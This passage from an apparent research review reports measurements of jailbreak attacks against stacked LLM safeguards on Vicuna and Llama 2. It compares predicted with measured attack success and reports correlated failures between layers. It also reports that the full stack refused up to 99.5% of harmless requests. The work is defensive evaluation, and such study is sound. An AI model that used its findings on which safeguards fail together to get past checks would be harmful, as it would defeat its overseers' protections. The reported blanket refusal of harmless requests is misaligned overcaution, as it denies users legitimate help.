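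A high block count doesn't prove that a layer is useful either. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 texts, but its φ with the unguarded model was 0.965, because nearly all the blocked texts would have failed anyway. The token filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520, so it stopped texts that would have succeeded.

### Predicted and measured stacks

A developer can predict a stack's residual by counting the requests that got past every member when the attack targeted each one separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stacks.

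| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

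None of the four pairs did better than its best member alone. The six-member stack did better than its best member, but by less than predicted. Multiplying the six separate rates would have given a far more optimistic 14% or so. The measured rate for all seven members is also higher than predicted, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

Chance may explain much of the gaps, which they attribute to interactions between the safeguards. An attack that succeeds 74% of the time with no safeguard, and whose repeated runs agree at a φ of 0.62, succeeds in both of two runs on about 67% of requests. If we treated those runs as tests of two layers that do nothing, we would predict that the stack lets through 67%, when it actually lets through 74%. That gap is about the same size as the gaps for the four pairs. A developer could reduce this error by attacking each layer several times and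 counting a request as exposed if any attempt succeeds, but would still need to attack the assembled stack to capture any interactions.

Interactions matter more for harmless requests. The full stack refused 83% of 100 such requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests. Vicuna alone refused 8%. The prediction would have been 81% if the members had refused independently, but it was lower because they refused some of the same requests. The full stack also refused 23 requests that no member had refused on its own. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 99.5%, compared with a prediction of 90%.

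Classifiers that only read and flag finished text can't create such extra refusals, unlike safeguards that change the model's reply. The classifiers' combined false alarm rate follows exactly from their decisions on the same inputs.

### How far the results carry over

The main result also held for the smaller attack. Its repeated runs on unguarded Vicuna agreed with an average φ of 0.296, and no pair without the guard model exceeded this by more than 0.030. But the φ values, from 0.033 to 0.326, were far below those for the main attack. The safeguards and requests were the same, so φ can't be a fixed property of a pair. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting φ with the attack and the guarded model, and treating estimates from weak attacks as an upper limit on diversity.

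Llama 2 gave less information, because the main attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests when no safeguard was present. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which varied too much to serve as a baseline. The stack without the guard model again did worse than predicted, letting through 6.3% of requests instead of 1.3%, while its best member alone let through 5.3%. With the guard model included, none of 300 attempts succeeded. The method therefore works best on weak systems, although it matters less there than on strong ones.

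Grading added uncertainty, because two automated graders agreed on 78% to 87% of a sample of Vicuna's answers. One author also reviewed 618 mostly difficult answers by hand and judged 494 to be harmful, compared with 402 for the graders. Using the human labels lowered the baseline from 0.620 to 0.594, but still no pair without the guard model exceeded it, so the main conclusion didn't depend on which labels were used.

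The study tests the methods for diversifying trained layers only indirectly. Three of its seven safeguards involve no training of their own, and of the other four, only the two probes share a labelled set. None of the layers were trained with negative correlation learning or another diversity penalty, and no two guard models differ only in architecture or objective.

### Direct comparisons of the methods

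A literature search found no study that compares several of these methods on the same safety dataset with the same labels. The closest results come from other tasks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines language models that judge the quality of answers. Two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In image networks, too, a new pretrained model helped more than a new seed. But the different language models didn't all learn from one fixed labelled set, and the best available pair may differ considerably from the average. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) compares a negative correlation penalty with two other penalties on the members' predictions. It covers neural network ensembles in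 general and leaves out changes of architecture, representation and objective.

A direct comparison would train one pair of layers with each method on the same labelled set and compare their joint misses at the same total false alarm rate. It would also score the unguarded model on the same texts and attack each assembled pair several times. It would need a large test set. If each layer misses 5% of harmful inputs, φ values of 0.5 and 0.6 correspond to joint miss rates of 2.6% and 3.1%. Separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 10,000 harmful examples for each pair, or fewer if both pairs are tested on the same examples.
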